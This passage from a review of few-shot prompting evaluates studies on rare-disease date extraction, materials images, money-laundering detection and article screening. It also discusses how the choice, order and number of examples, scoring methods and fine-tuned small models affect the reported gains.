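GPT-4o's few-shot score for ordinary diseases was 0.518, compared with 0.491 for the older BioClinicalBERT. The difference is small, the BioClinicalBERT score has no confidence interval, and the two studies may have counted correct answers differently. The results therefore don't establish that few-shot prompting beats a small model fine-tuned on the same labels.

### Dates in French hospital reports

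Bannour, Assié and colleagues (2026) worked with far fewer labels in *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*. They wanted models to find the dates linked to a rare-disease diagnosis or a phenotype (here, an abnormality such as seizures) in French hospital reports. Registries need these dates to calculate how long patients waited for a diagnosis.

The team labelled 85 reports from Necker Hospital in Paris. It used 22 to write the prompt examples, 21 to refine the prompts and 42 for testing. The test reports contain 70 links between a diagnosis and a date, and 356 between a phenotype and a date. Every prompt for a given task had the same examples, six for diagnoses and 14 for phenotypes. The team kept adding examples of cases the model had got wrong on the 21 development reports until the results were satisfactory. The study is therefore closer than RareDis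 to the situation of a team that can label only a few dozen documents.

Bannour and colleagues tested four open models, which ran on their own server so that no patient data left it. Each model had four versions of the prompt. Some asked for a short explanation before the answer, and some included a list of all dates in the report. These are the best F1 scores for each model:

| | Diagnoses, zero-shot | Diagnoses, few-shot | Phenotypes, zero-shot | Phenotypes, few-shot |
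|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

All four models improved on diagnoses, but most of the gains are small for a test set with 70 links. For example, Qwen2.5's best zero-shot score has an interval of 0.57 to 0.78, which includes its few-shot score of 0.72. Llama 3.3 has the clearest gain. With the same version of the prompt, its interval is 0.43 to 0.65 without examples and 0.64 to 0.83 with them.

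Bannour and colleagues describe the benefit of examples for diagnoses as consistent. Across the 16 combinations of model and prompt version, examples raised the diagnosis score in 11, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The phenotype score rose in eight, fell in six and stayed the same in two.

The largest improvements were in combinations that had started out badly. Without examples, an explanation or a list of dates, Qwen3 had an F1 of 0.25 on diagnoses. It found 61% of the right dates, but only 16% of the dates it gave were right. With six examples, its precision rose to 48% and its F1 to 0.57. The examples evidently led it to list fewer dates unrelated to the diagnosis. Asking for an explanation instead of giving examples raised the F1 almost as much, to 0.50.

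Qwen2.5 had less to gain, perhaps because the team had refined the prompts with that model. It already had the highest zero-shot scores on both tasks.

Diagnoses may also be easier to demonstrate with examples. Each report tends to mention few different rare diseases, and 40 of the 70 links are to the report's own date. Phenotypes are more numerous and often much further from their dates in the text. With Qwen2.5, F1 fell to between 0.29 and 0.36 for phenotypes more than 1,999 characters from their date, even though the 14 examples included some long-distance cases.

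A human reviewer then checked Qwen2.5's answers against the reports. For diagnoses, the simplest zero-shot prompt had a precision of 0.61 under exact matching and 0.85 according to the reviewer. With examples added, the same prompt scored 0.58 and 0.74. Many of the answers that exact matching had counted as errors were correct dates that the annotators had missed, or dates attached to a second name for the same disease. Low scores in this task therefore partly reflect disagreement with the annotators. The reviewer did not check for dates that Qwen2.5 had failed to find, although examples had helped it most by reducing these omissions.

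The team also tested Qwen2.5 on a larger collection of English hospital records, with 120 test documents and 6,008 links to dates. Ten examples raised recall from 0.47 to 0.53 with the best prompt version, but precision fell from 0.35 to 0.32 and F1 stayed at 0.40. In the other three versions, F1 rose by 0.01 to 0.05. These results don't contradict the French one, because the task was broader and the examples were sampled from the training data rather than chosen for their difficulty. They do suggest that the gains for diagnoses would not extend to every kind of medical event.

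### Microscope images of materials

Examples can also be images paired with questions and answers. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced MatCha, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images that materials scientists use. GPT-4o wrote 994 of the questions from figures in published articles, and two doctoral researchers checked them. The team made the other 506 from three collections of electron microscope images that already had expert labels.

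On the 506 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52.17% without examples to 73.52% with 16. On the 994 questions from articles, it rose only from 62.58% to 65.19%. Human experts scored about 89% on both sets.

Most of the gain on the 506 questions came from one task, in which the model had to say whether an image of a titanium alloy showed a needle-like structure, a layered one, or a mixture of layers and rounded grains. GPT-4o got 161 of the 267 questions in this task right without examples and 238 with 16 examples. Its correct answers rose from 82 to 112 on the 206 questions about steel, and from 21 to 22 on the 33 about defects in crystals.

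Two examples were enough to raise the titanium score to 234, although two images can show at most two of the three structures. GPT-4o probably had some idea of what the structures were and needed to see how they looked in this collection. The examples came at random from the same source as each question, so they would have helped with this. The 994 questions from articles cover many instruments and materials, so a random example is less likely to be relevant.

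Other models responded very differently. These are their accuracies on the 506 questions, in per cent:

| | No examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.17 | 68.97 | 70.55 | 68.38 | 73.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.71 | 71.54 | 69.76 | 72.92 | 75.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.59 | 42.69 | 76.09 | 78.26 | 61.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.80 | 55.93 | 54.94 | 56.13 | 49.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.66 | 34.19 | 38.34 | 32.41 | 34.58 |
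| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 25.49 | 23.32 | 24.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 506 questions, chance can easily move a score by about four points, but it can't explain swings as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The model got only 27% of the titanium questions right with two examples, which is worse than random guessing, and 82% with four. A score below chance means that something in the prompt was steering the model away from the right answers, though Lai and colleagues did not establish what.

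LLaVA stopped giving valid answers and scored zero when the prompt had eight or more examples, probably because it could not handle such a long input. These scores therefore don't measure its knowledge of materials. On the questions from articles, two examples raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 53.32% to 64.59%, a much bigger gain than GPT-4o's. The examples may have helped mainly by showing it how to answer, since it tended to ignore instructions in a separate test without images.

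Lai and colleagues suggest that examples can bring out a model's knowledge of the field in some cases and add noise in others. Their results also support the narrower conclusion that a gain measured with one model is a poor guide to the gain with another, even on the same images with the same number of examples.

### Money laundering

The materials study used models from 2023 to 2025. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Qwen3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although these are also several releases behind the strongest models of late 2026. Its data are artificial bank transfers, some of which belong to money-laundering schemes. The models had to decide whether a transfer was illicit and, if so, which of eight types of scheme it belonged to, such as a "fan-out", in which one account sends money to many others.

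The two original test sets each contain more than a million transfers, and only about one in 800 in the first set is illicit. Running a language model on all of them would be very expensive, so Nitarach and colleagues kept every illicit transfer and a sample of the legitimate ones. This left 3,753 transfers in the first set and 2,268 in the second, with a third of each set illicit. To estimate how a model would do on the full data, they weighted each remaining transfer by the number of original transfers it stood for. Most legitimate transfers in the first set have a weight of about 470.

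These weights greatly affect F1. A program that labels every transfer illicit has an F1 of 50% on the smaller set but only 0.246% on the full data, where nearly all the transfers it flags are legitimate.

Seven open models were each tested with no examples and with 12, made up of one for each type of scheme and four legitimate transfers. The examples helped the models name the scheme. In the first set, macro F1 rose for all seven models, by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, went from 7.6% to 18.4%. In the second set, six of the seven improved. Even the best scores are low, and some of the gain may only reflect the models using a wider range of scheme names. Without examples, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same name in 70% of the cases it judged illicit. With examples, its most common name was a different one, which it gave in 52% of such cases.

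Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help the models detect money laundering. In the first set, every weighted F1 score was between 0.230% and 0.253%, with or without examples, which is about the score from labelling everything illicit. None of the seven differences between zero-shot and few-shot prompting was statistically clear. In the second set, the only clear difference was for GPT-OSS-20B, which did worse with examples.

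However, the prompts contained an unfilled placeholder where the identity of the transfer should have been, so the models were not told which transfer to judge. In 324 cases in the first set and 297 in the second, that transfer was not in the prompt at all. A human investigator could not have done the task properly either. Nitarach and colleagues acknowledge that the errors can't be blamed on the models' reasoning alone. They have released corrected prompts but have not yet tested any language model on them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether examples could help with detection when the prompt is complete. Gains in naming schemes are easier to explain, because a model can recognise a pattern in the surrounding transfers without knowing which one is in question.

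The examples also took up about 30,000 tokens, which was often too much for Qwen3.5-27B, which the team had set up with a limited input length. The model returned no answer for about 38% of the transfers in the first set, up from 12% without examples. Its recall fell from 82.9% to 54.5%, mostly because a missing answer counted as "legitimate".

The team also ran a smaller test with three commercial models on 198 transfers, 22 for each type of scheme and 22 legitimate ones. These are the results for the basic prompts:

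| | Right category, zero-shot | Right category, few-shot | Detection F1, zero-shot | Detection F1, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43 of 198 | 56 of 198 | 89.0% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 of 198 | 54 of 198 | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 198 | 52 of 198 | 91.5% | 90.8% |

Labelling all 198 transfers illicit would give a detection F1 of 94.1%, because 176 of them are illicit. No model reached that figure with any of the six prompts tried, although the detection scores look excellent. The few-shot prompts helped the models name the type of scheme, particularly DeepSeek and Claude. Those prompts also included extra information, such as which accounts mainly sent or received money, so the examples may explain only part of the improvement.

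### Choosing articles for medical reviews

Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, tested models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on a common task in medical research, deciding which articles belong in a systematic review. They used 15 datasets, each about a different class of drugs. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 when the articles are ranked perfectly.

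The best zero-shot set-ups averaged just over 0.4, and adding examples raised this to almost 0.5. Naive Bayes, a decades-old method that classifies texts by how often each word occurs, scored 0.5, as did fine-tuned models of the same general type as BioClinicalBERT. A well-tuned random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.55.

The examples came from the part of each dataset not used for testing, and the conventional methods also learned from labelled articles. On this evidence, a team with that many labels would gain little from a large language model. For a team with very few labels, the zero-shot score is more relevant, because naive Bayes needs training data.

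### When examples helped

In these studies, the subject area is a poor guide to how much examples will help, because gains often differ more within a single study than between fields. In the rare-disease texts, the same model gained 0.204 on diseases and nothing on symptoms. In the materials images, GPT-4o gained 29 percentage points on titanium alloys and three on crystal defects.

The gains were clearest where a few examples could show how a particular dataset used its labels, such as which phrases count as a disease or what a layered alloy looks like in one collection of images. This fits the earlier evidence that models can learn some new links between inputs and labels from a prompt. The gains were much smaller where the boundary between labels was unclear or where the examples had little in common with the question.

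Examples were less reliable at correcting models that give too many positive answers. Even with examples, GPT-4o kept listing signs as symptoms and the open models kept labelling legitimate transfers as illicit, though the faulty prompts may explain the errors on transfers. Examples greatly reduced Qwen3's false positives on dates, so they can sometimes help.

The French study is the best guide for teams with only a few dozen labelled documents, and its gains were uneven. In the rare-disease and article studies, the examples came from large labelled collections, so their results are less relevant to such teams.

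The evidence for newer models is mixed. Three examples gave almost no benefit in Sharma and Chopra's programming tests, but the gains in naming money-laundering schemes suggest that examples can still help when a task has its own set of labels.

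## How the choice, order and number of examples change the score

A published few-shot score often comes from a single prompt. Suppose a clinic has 20 labelled reports and wants to put eight of them in its prompt. It can choose the eight in 125,970 ways and arrange each choice in 40,320 orders, which makes about five billion possible prompts. If the clinic tests only one of these, another might score several points higher or lower.

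### Luck with examples and luck with test items

The score can be written as a sum:

observed score = μ + d + e

Here μ is the true average performance, meaning the score averaged over all the prompts the team might have drawn and all the items it might have tested. The effect of the examples in this particular prompt is d, and e is the effect of the items that happened to be in the test set. If a team draws R prompts independently, runs each on the same n items and averages the scores, the variance of that average is roughly

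variance = (draw variance)/R + (item variance)/n

Suppose the true average accuracy is 80%, and accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The draw variance is 0.04² = 0.0016. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the item variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is the square root of the total, and it is a typical distance between the measured score and the true average.

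| Prompts (R) | Test items (n) | Draw variance / R | Item variance / n | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.00160 | 0.00160 | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 100 | 0.00032 | 0.00160 | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 100 | 0.00008 | 0.00160 | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 400 | 0.00160 | 0.00040 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 400 | 0.00032 | 0.00040 | 2.7 points |

In this case, five prompts on 100 items give about the same precision as one prompt on 400. With eight examples each, the five prompts need up to 40 labelled examples but require 300 fewer test labels. Adding more prompts helps little, because the error from the 100 items stays at 4 points.

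The formula assumes that a set of examples raises or lowers the score equally on all items, but an example about kidney drugs may help on kidney reports and hurt on others. Averaging over several prompts also reduces this variation between items, so the formula slightly overstates the error when R is large. The formula also assumes independent draws, but two random sets of eight from the same 20 reports share 3.2 reports on average. Five such prompts therefore reduce the error less than five independent ones would.

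A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, so its score doesn't depend on which examples are chosen. If a team compares zero-shot and few-shot prompting on the same test items, luck with the items affects both scores and partly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Luck with the examples doesn't cancel, because it affects only the few-shot score. One set of examples is enough for a hospital that is testing the fixed prompt it will use, but a paper that recommends few-shot prompting in general needs to test several sets.

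In *LAMUS*, a study of sentences from court opinions, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) ran one prompt ten times with different random seeds, which change the random choices a model makes as it writes. Accuracy stayed between 73.7% and 75.6%. The result was repeatable for that prompt, but the runs didn't test other sets of examples, which could have a much larger effect.

### Random, similar and balanced examples

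Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, measured the effect of individual examples. For ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they used each of 1,119 training questions as the only example in a prompt. They tested every example on all 1,172 test questions, for a total of about 1.3 million prompts per model. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B varied widely with the example, and some examples brought it below the zero-shot score. This variation is unlikely to come from luck with the test items, since every example was tested on the same questions.

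The researchers hoped to predict good examples from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. No measure they tried had a rank correlation with accuracy stronger than 0.33, positive or negative, and none picked out the best example on ARC-Challenge. The two main models had only 3 billion weights and had not been trained to follow instructions. Accuracy would probably vary less with several examples in each prompt, because good and bad examples partly offset each other.

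Choosing examples that are similar to the query works better, as it did for the rare-disease texts. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' queries in 77 classes. The prompts for Llama-3.1-8B had at least 77 examples, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the query. Some prompts had the same number of examples from every class, while others did not control the number per class.

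The best prompt contained the 77 most similar examples, regardless of class. Using the most similar example from each class instead gave an accuracy of 83.4%. With 70 per class, accuracy fell to 67.4%, even though all the examples came from the right dataset. Random examples that were not balanced by class did better in such long prompts, reaching 82.3% with 5,390 examples. Upasani and colleagues suggest that similar examples become repetitive as more are added and that random ones add variety, but they did not test this explanation separately.

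Balancing the examples across classes has a clear advantage in short prompts, which might otherwise leave out a class. It can also misrepresent how common each class is. If 2% of reports describe a complication but half of the examples do, a model may report too many complications. Upasani and colleagues preferred unbalanced prompts, but they measured overall accuracy, which can hide poor results on rare classes. Their preference may therefore not suit a team looking for rare events.

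When examples are chosen by similarity, the score still depends on chance, because the pool of labelled examples is itself a sample. Each query always gets the same examples from a fixed pool, which hides this variation. Another hospital with 60 labelled reports would have different ones, and the nearest neighbours among them might be much less useful.

### The order of the examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (first released in 2021) that the order of the examples alone could change accuracy by up to 30% in some models, according to *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026). *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, also 2021) showed that differences between prompts could be large enough to reverse an experiment's conclusion.

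A prompt may bias a model towards one answer, for instance because that label appears most often or comes last in the examples. Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no extra labelled data. They replaced the query with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability the model gave each label. They then divided each label's probability for a real query by its recorded value and rescaled the results to sum to one.

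Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when the input is "N/A" and 0.6 when it is a real sentence. Dividing the real sentence's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for "yes" and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 for "no". Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives "no" a probability of 0.61, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The method requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide, and it can't correct an error that affects only some queries.

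Newer evidence suggests that order has a smaller effect, at least in long prompts. Upasani and colleagues repeated each Banking77 setting with ten random orders and found that accuracy varied by 2–3%. According to their appendix, the repeated runs also changed which examples were selected, so order alone may account for less. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, and the prompts had at least 77 examples. In prompts that long, one badly placed example has much less influence than in short prompts such as Ming Liu's, where the position of a single label could decide the answer.

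### Four responses to more examples

Dwivedi and Soni varied the number of examples from zero to eight for five models. The task was to sort 200 news articles into four topics, so it required no specialist knowledge. These are the macro F1 scores:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
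| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Dwivedi and Soni report that Gemini and GPT-4o-mini improved slightly as examples were added. Llama 3.1 8B did badly without examples, recovered with one and collapsed again with eight. Llama 4 Scout did best with no examples, and its score rose and fell as they were added. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest zero-shot score, dropped sharply with two examples and partly recovered with more.

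The study used permutation tests to check some of these differences. Each test randomly reassigns the answers between the zero-shot and few-shot conditions 10,000 times and counts how often the difference in F1 is at least as large as the real one. If the examples made no difference, gaps that large should turn up often. Gaps as large as the gain of 0.341 for Llama 3.1 8B and the losses of 0.122 to 0.272 for Llama 3.3 70B almost never did (p < 0.0001). The best gains for GPT-4o-mini (0.052, p = 0.12) and Gemini (0.036, p = 0.23) could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles, by the study's estimate.

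These tests account for chance in the selection of test items, but not in the selection of examples. The study used one fixed set of examples for each number, so going from two to three examples also changed which examples the model saw. The rises and falls in Llama 4 Scout's score may therefore have little to do with the number of examples. Showing that two examples are worse than three would require testing each number with many different sets.

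Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples make Llama 3.3 70B deliberate about them, while a larger number returns it to giving short answers. A simpler possibility is that the shorter prompts leave out some labels, since one, two or three examples can't cover all four topics, while five or eight can. That fits the partial recovery, but not the better score with one example than with two. Examples lowered this model's score even though its zero-shot score was strong.

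### Prompts with thousands of examples

Models can now accept prompts containing hundreds or thousands of examples, which is known as many-shot prompting. In the Banking77 experiments, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose with the number of examples and levelled off at around 50 to 70 per class, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total. At 70 per class, the prompt filled the model's 128,000-token input, so the experiment couldn't test larger numbers. With randomly chosen examples, accuracy was 80.8% at 50 per class and 82.3% at 70, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

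Llama-3.3-70B made better use of small and moderate numbers of examples, but the smaller model caught up as the prompts grew, and Llama-3.3-70B lost accuracy at the longest length. On other tasks, most of the improvement came from the first few examples. On FDA, a benchmark for extracting information from documents, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 86.8% with four examples and to 89.7% with 32. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 51.9% with four examples but fell to 48.8% with 32. English-to-German translation improved from 34.5 to 37.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

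Few teams in specialised fields have thousands of labelled examples to put in a prompt. The more relevant result for them is that 77 well-chosen examples did about as well as 5,390 random ones, although choosing the 77 for each query still required a large labelled pool.

### Why more examples hurt in the legal corpus

In *LAMUS*, accuracy moved in the opposite direction. The task was to label sentences from Texas criminal opinions as facts, issues, rules, analysis, conclusions or other. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B:

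| Examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 67.23 | 65.07 | 66.15 | 64.91 | 65.53 | 60.43 | 59.04 | 53.94 |

Accuracy was nearly flat from five to 40 examples and fell only after that, although Wang and colleagues describe a steady decline. Of the 647 test sentences, 401 were facts, so answering "fact" every time would score 61.98%. The zero-shot prompt got 34 more sentences right than that, and the prompt with 100 examples got 52 fewer. This drop of 86 correct answers is too large to attribute to the choice of test sentences.

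Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to domain mismatch. The examples described generic legal situations, while the test sentences used the language of Texas criminal courts. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the Banking77 results, where the examples came from the same dataset as the queries and a similar small model improved. But nobody tested it by replacing the generic examples with the same number of Texas sentences. The team could have done this with the 2,585 labelled Texas sentences it used for fine-tuning.

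The balance of the examples could explain the result equally well. They came in groups of five, one sentence per category, so only a fifth were facts, compared with 62% of the test sentences. A long, evenly balanced prompt may have led the model to use the label "fact" too rarely. A fall of 21 percentage points in recall on facts would by itself account for the whole drop. Comparing recall on facts at each number of examples would show whether this happened.

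The groups also contained no examples of "other", but this can't explain the decline. Wang and colleagues report accuracy both with and without the 35 "other" sentences, and the two sets of figures imply that the model got none of those sentences right at any number of examples, including zero.

Another possible explanation is the model's small size, at 8 billion weights. However, a larger model can also score lower when given examples. SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal text, scored 67.39% without examples and 67.70% with five, but only 54.40% with one and 59.51% with four. Nobody tested it with more than five examples, the range where LLaMA's large drop occurred. Small size alone does not explain the drop either, since Llama-3.1-8B, a later version in the same family, handled thousands of banking examples, though its longer input may have helped.

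The format of the prompt mattered as much as the number of examples. With five examples, LLaMA-3-8B scored 50.54% with the study's original template and 65.07% with a standardised one. This 14.5-point difference is larger than the decline from zero to 100 examples. The advice in *LAMUS* to avoid few-shot prompting for legal sentences is therefore too broad. The experiment shows that one collection of generic, evenly balanced examples did not help a small model, and that using many of them lowered its score.

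### Stronger models gain less on familiar tasks

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared no examples with four for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. These are the macro F1 scores, in per cent, when the models answered directly:

| | GPT-5.2, zero-shot | GPT-5.2, 4-shot | Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | Qwen3-8B, 4-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
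| News topics | 87.86 | 88.53 | 78.28 | 86.04 |
| Types of question | 92.58 | 93.38 | 81.82 | 78.33 |
| Sentiment | 95.26 | 96.04 | 92.94 | 93.81 |
| Irony in tweets | 85.87 | 86.70 | 44.02 | 60.65 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 74.95 | 75.97 | 31.97 | 42.30 |

With four examples instead of none, GPT-5.2 gained about one point or less on every task when it answered directly, and 0.9 to 3.2 points when it reasoned step by step first. Qwen3-8B gained more than ten points on irony and sarcasm with either way of answering, but lost 3.5 points on question types when it answered directly. Guo and colleagues ran each zero-shot setting five times but do not report the spread of the four-example scores, so the smallest gains are uncertain.

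GPT-5.2 had little room to improve on sentiment, but its gain was also small on sarcasm, where it was still far from perfect. It could probably already identify the task without examples, and four tweets could do little to improve its recognition of sarcasm. Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of only 32% on the same task without examples. With two possible answers, it must have been systematically choosing the wrong one. Examples can correct that, but its accuracy with them was still only 44%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

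Asking the model to reason step by step sometimes raised scores more than giving it examples did. On irony, Qwen3-8B scored 44.02 with neither, 60.65 with examples alone, 66.07 with reasoning alone and 78.17 with both.

In mathematics, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that examples did not improve the reasoning of fairly strong open models such as Qwen2.5-72B. The study tested seven ways of choosing eight worked solutions, and in most cases accuracy was no better than with a simple instruction to reason step by step. Replacing half of the words in the solutions with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that the models made little use of the solutions. Older or weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, did benefit from the examples.

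These results should not be extended to tasks that depend on annotation conventions, because a mathematics problem has one right answer regardless of who labels it, and a strong model can interpret the question without examples.

### Gains and losses created by the scoring

Some of the sensitivity to prompts comes from how software reads the answers. Cheng and colleagues found that common evaluation programs took the last number in a solution as the answer. Models given no examples often put their answer in a marked box and then kept writing, so the programs counted correct solutions as wrong. Examples appeared to improve the models' mathematics because they led the models to end with the answer. After the team changed the program to read the box, zero-shot prompting scored higher than prompting with examples.

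The same problem probably explains one of the largest gains in the many-shot study. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 38.8% to 93.7% with four examples. But *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B averaged 83% on these questions without examples when the scoring accepted any wording of the right answer. The larger model could almost certainly answer most of the questions correctly without examples too.

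Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of rigid scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the permitted options. In the other method, a separate language model acted as a judge of whether the full answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates fell from 28 percentage points with the conventional method to 0.5 with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

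This is strong evidence that some scoring methods exaggerate the effect of wording, but weaker evidence about few-shot prompting, because the templates changed the instructions and answer format, not the examples. A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. When people checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions, only 52% of the questions had the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. Gains on some questions had offset losses on others. A clinic that needs to know which patients a system will miss could not learn this from a stable average.

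Scoring problems affected the shot-count study too. With five examples, the first program Dwivedi and Soni used could not read 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers, which gave an F1 of 0.256. A second program raised it to 0.785. They say the first program missed labels inside longer sentences, but the code they print would have found such labels, so the cause remains unclear. With two examples, the second program could read every answer and F1 was still only 0.635, so the low score seems to come from wrong labels rather than unreadable answers.

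In *LAMUS*, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.41% with all three types of prompt. A program that always answered "other" would get the same score, because 5.41% of the test sentences have that label. Wang and colleagues mention trouble reading the model's output, and the software may well have recorded every unreadable answer as "other". A count of unreadable answers, which Dwivedi and Soni recommend publishing beside F1, would have made it clear that the score did not measure the model's grasp of law.

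## Few-shot prompting compared with other uses of the same labels

A team with 100 labelled reports could train a small model on them or fine-tune a large one instead of putting them in a prompt. It could also write better instructions and use no examples.

Small models for this purpose are usually relatives of BERT, a Google model from 2018 with roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's weights. The team trains the model on most of its labels and normally keeps some back to decide when to stop training. Fine-tuning a large model uses labels in the same way. Most teams do it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that improvements typically appear with 50 to 100 training examples. A team that works on its prompt instructions never shows the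 model a label. It runs each draft on labelled reports, reads the mistakes and rewrites the instructions, so the labels act as a validation set.

Fine-tuning a large model on very few labels already looked strong in 2022. Besides their RAFT entry, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 11 billion weights on nine standard datasets, using 20 to 70 examples for each. Its median accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 66.6% for few-shot GPT-3, which was 16 times larger. Training took half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2. However, the smaller model scored 66.9% before this fine-tuning, about the same as few-shot GPT-3, because its developers had already trained it on many other tasks. The labels added 5.5 points.

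### How many labels a small model needs

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, looked for the number of labelled examples at which tuned models overtake prompted ones. They used eight English datasets and eight models, from BERT to Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, and increased the number of labelled examples from ten to the full dataset. They ran each fine-tuning experiment with BERT-type models 100 times and most other experiments 20 times, but ran those with GPT-4o-mini only ten times because of its cost. Each run drew new training and prompt examples.

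They report two break-even points. At the average break-even point, the tuned model's mean macro F1 passes the prompted model's. At the worst-case point, the tuned model's mean minus one standard deviation passes the prompted model's mean plus one standard deviation. Suppose the tuned model averages 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the prompted model averages 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The tuned model is ahead on average, but a poor tuned run (0.84) still scores below a good prompted run (0.85), so the tuned model needs more labels to reach the worst-case point.

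If scores vary independently and follow a bell curve, a single tuned run beats a single prompted run half the time at the average point and 84% to 92% of the time at the worst-case point. The worst-case figure is therefore more useful to a team that will train only one model.

These are the numbers of labels that fine-tuned small models needed on five of the datasets, with the average point before the worst-case point:

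| | Task | To pass zero-shot prompting | To pass few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment, 2 classes | 350, then 900 | 9,000, then 20,000 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 4,250, then 6,000 | 5,000, then never |
| AG News | News topics, 4 classes | 40, then 60 | 300, then 800 |
| SNIPS | Requests to a voice assistant, 7 classes | 30, then 40 | 50, then never |
| DBPedia | Topics, 14 classes | 40, then 40 | 50, then 100 |

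Pecher and colleagues report that a tuned model needs about 100 labels on average to outperform few-shot prompting, and 100–200% more when variance is taken into account. That average is a poor guide for planning because the number needed to outperform the best few-shot model ranged from 50 to 9,000 across the eight datasets, with a median of about 340. On SNIPS, the tuned model was better on average from 50 labels. Even with all 15,000, however, it did not beat few-shot prompting in the worst case, because few-shot scores varied so much that a lucky prompt could still compete. Most of this variation came from the random choice of examples.

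The four two-class datasets needed far more labels than the others, and Pecher and colleagues identify the number of classes as the main reason. But the two-class tasks also require closer reading, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The other four sort texts by topic or type of request, which a few words often reveal. Eight datasets are too few to separate these explanations. For a specialised team, whether the vocabulary reveals the answer may matter more than the number of classes.

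The prompted models date from 2024 or earlier. Some may have been trained on these public datasets, which would raise the break-even points. All the models were prompted in a single format developed on Mistral-7B, which would tend to lower the break-even points for the other models.

In later comparisons, small models often needed several hundred labels to overtake a model used without further training. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tested a tool that finds personal data without any training by the user. XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model, overtook the tool after training on about 500 labelled examples of artificial English text. On artificial medical text it needed about 1,000, and led by only 0.473 to 0.464. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), a small model trained on 500 labelled pairs of political texts was better than the best prompt at ranking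 texts by grandstanding. It needed more labels to make errors as small as the prompt's.

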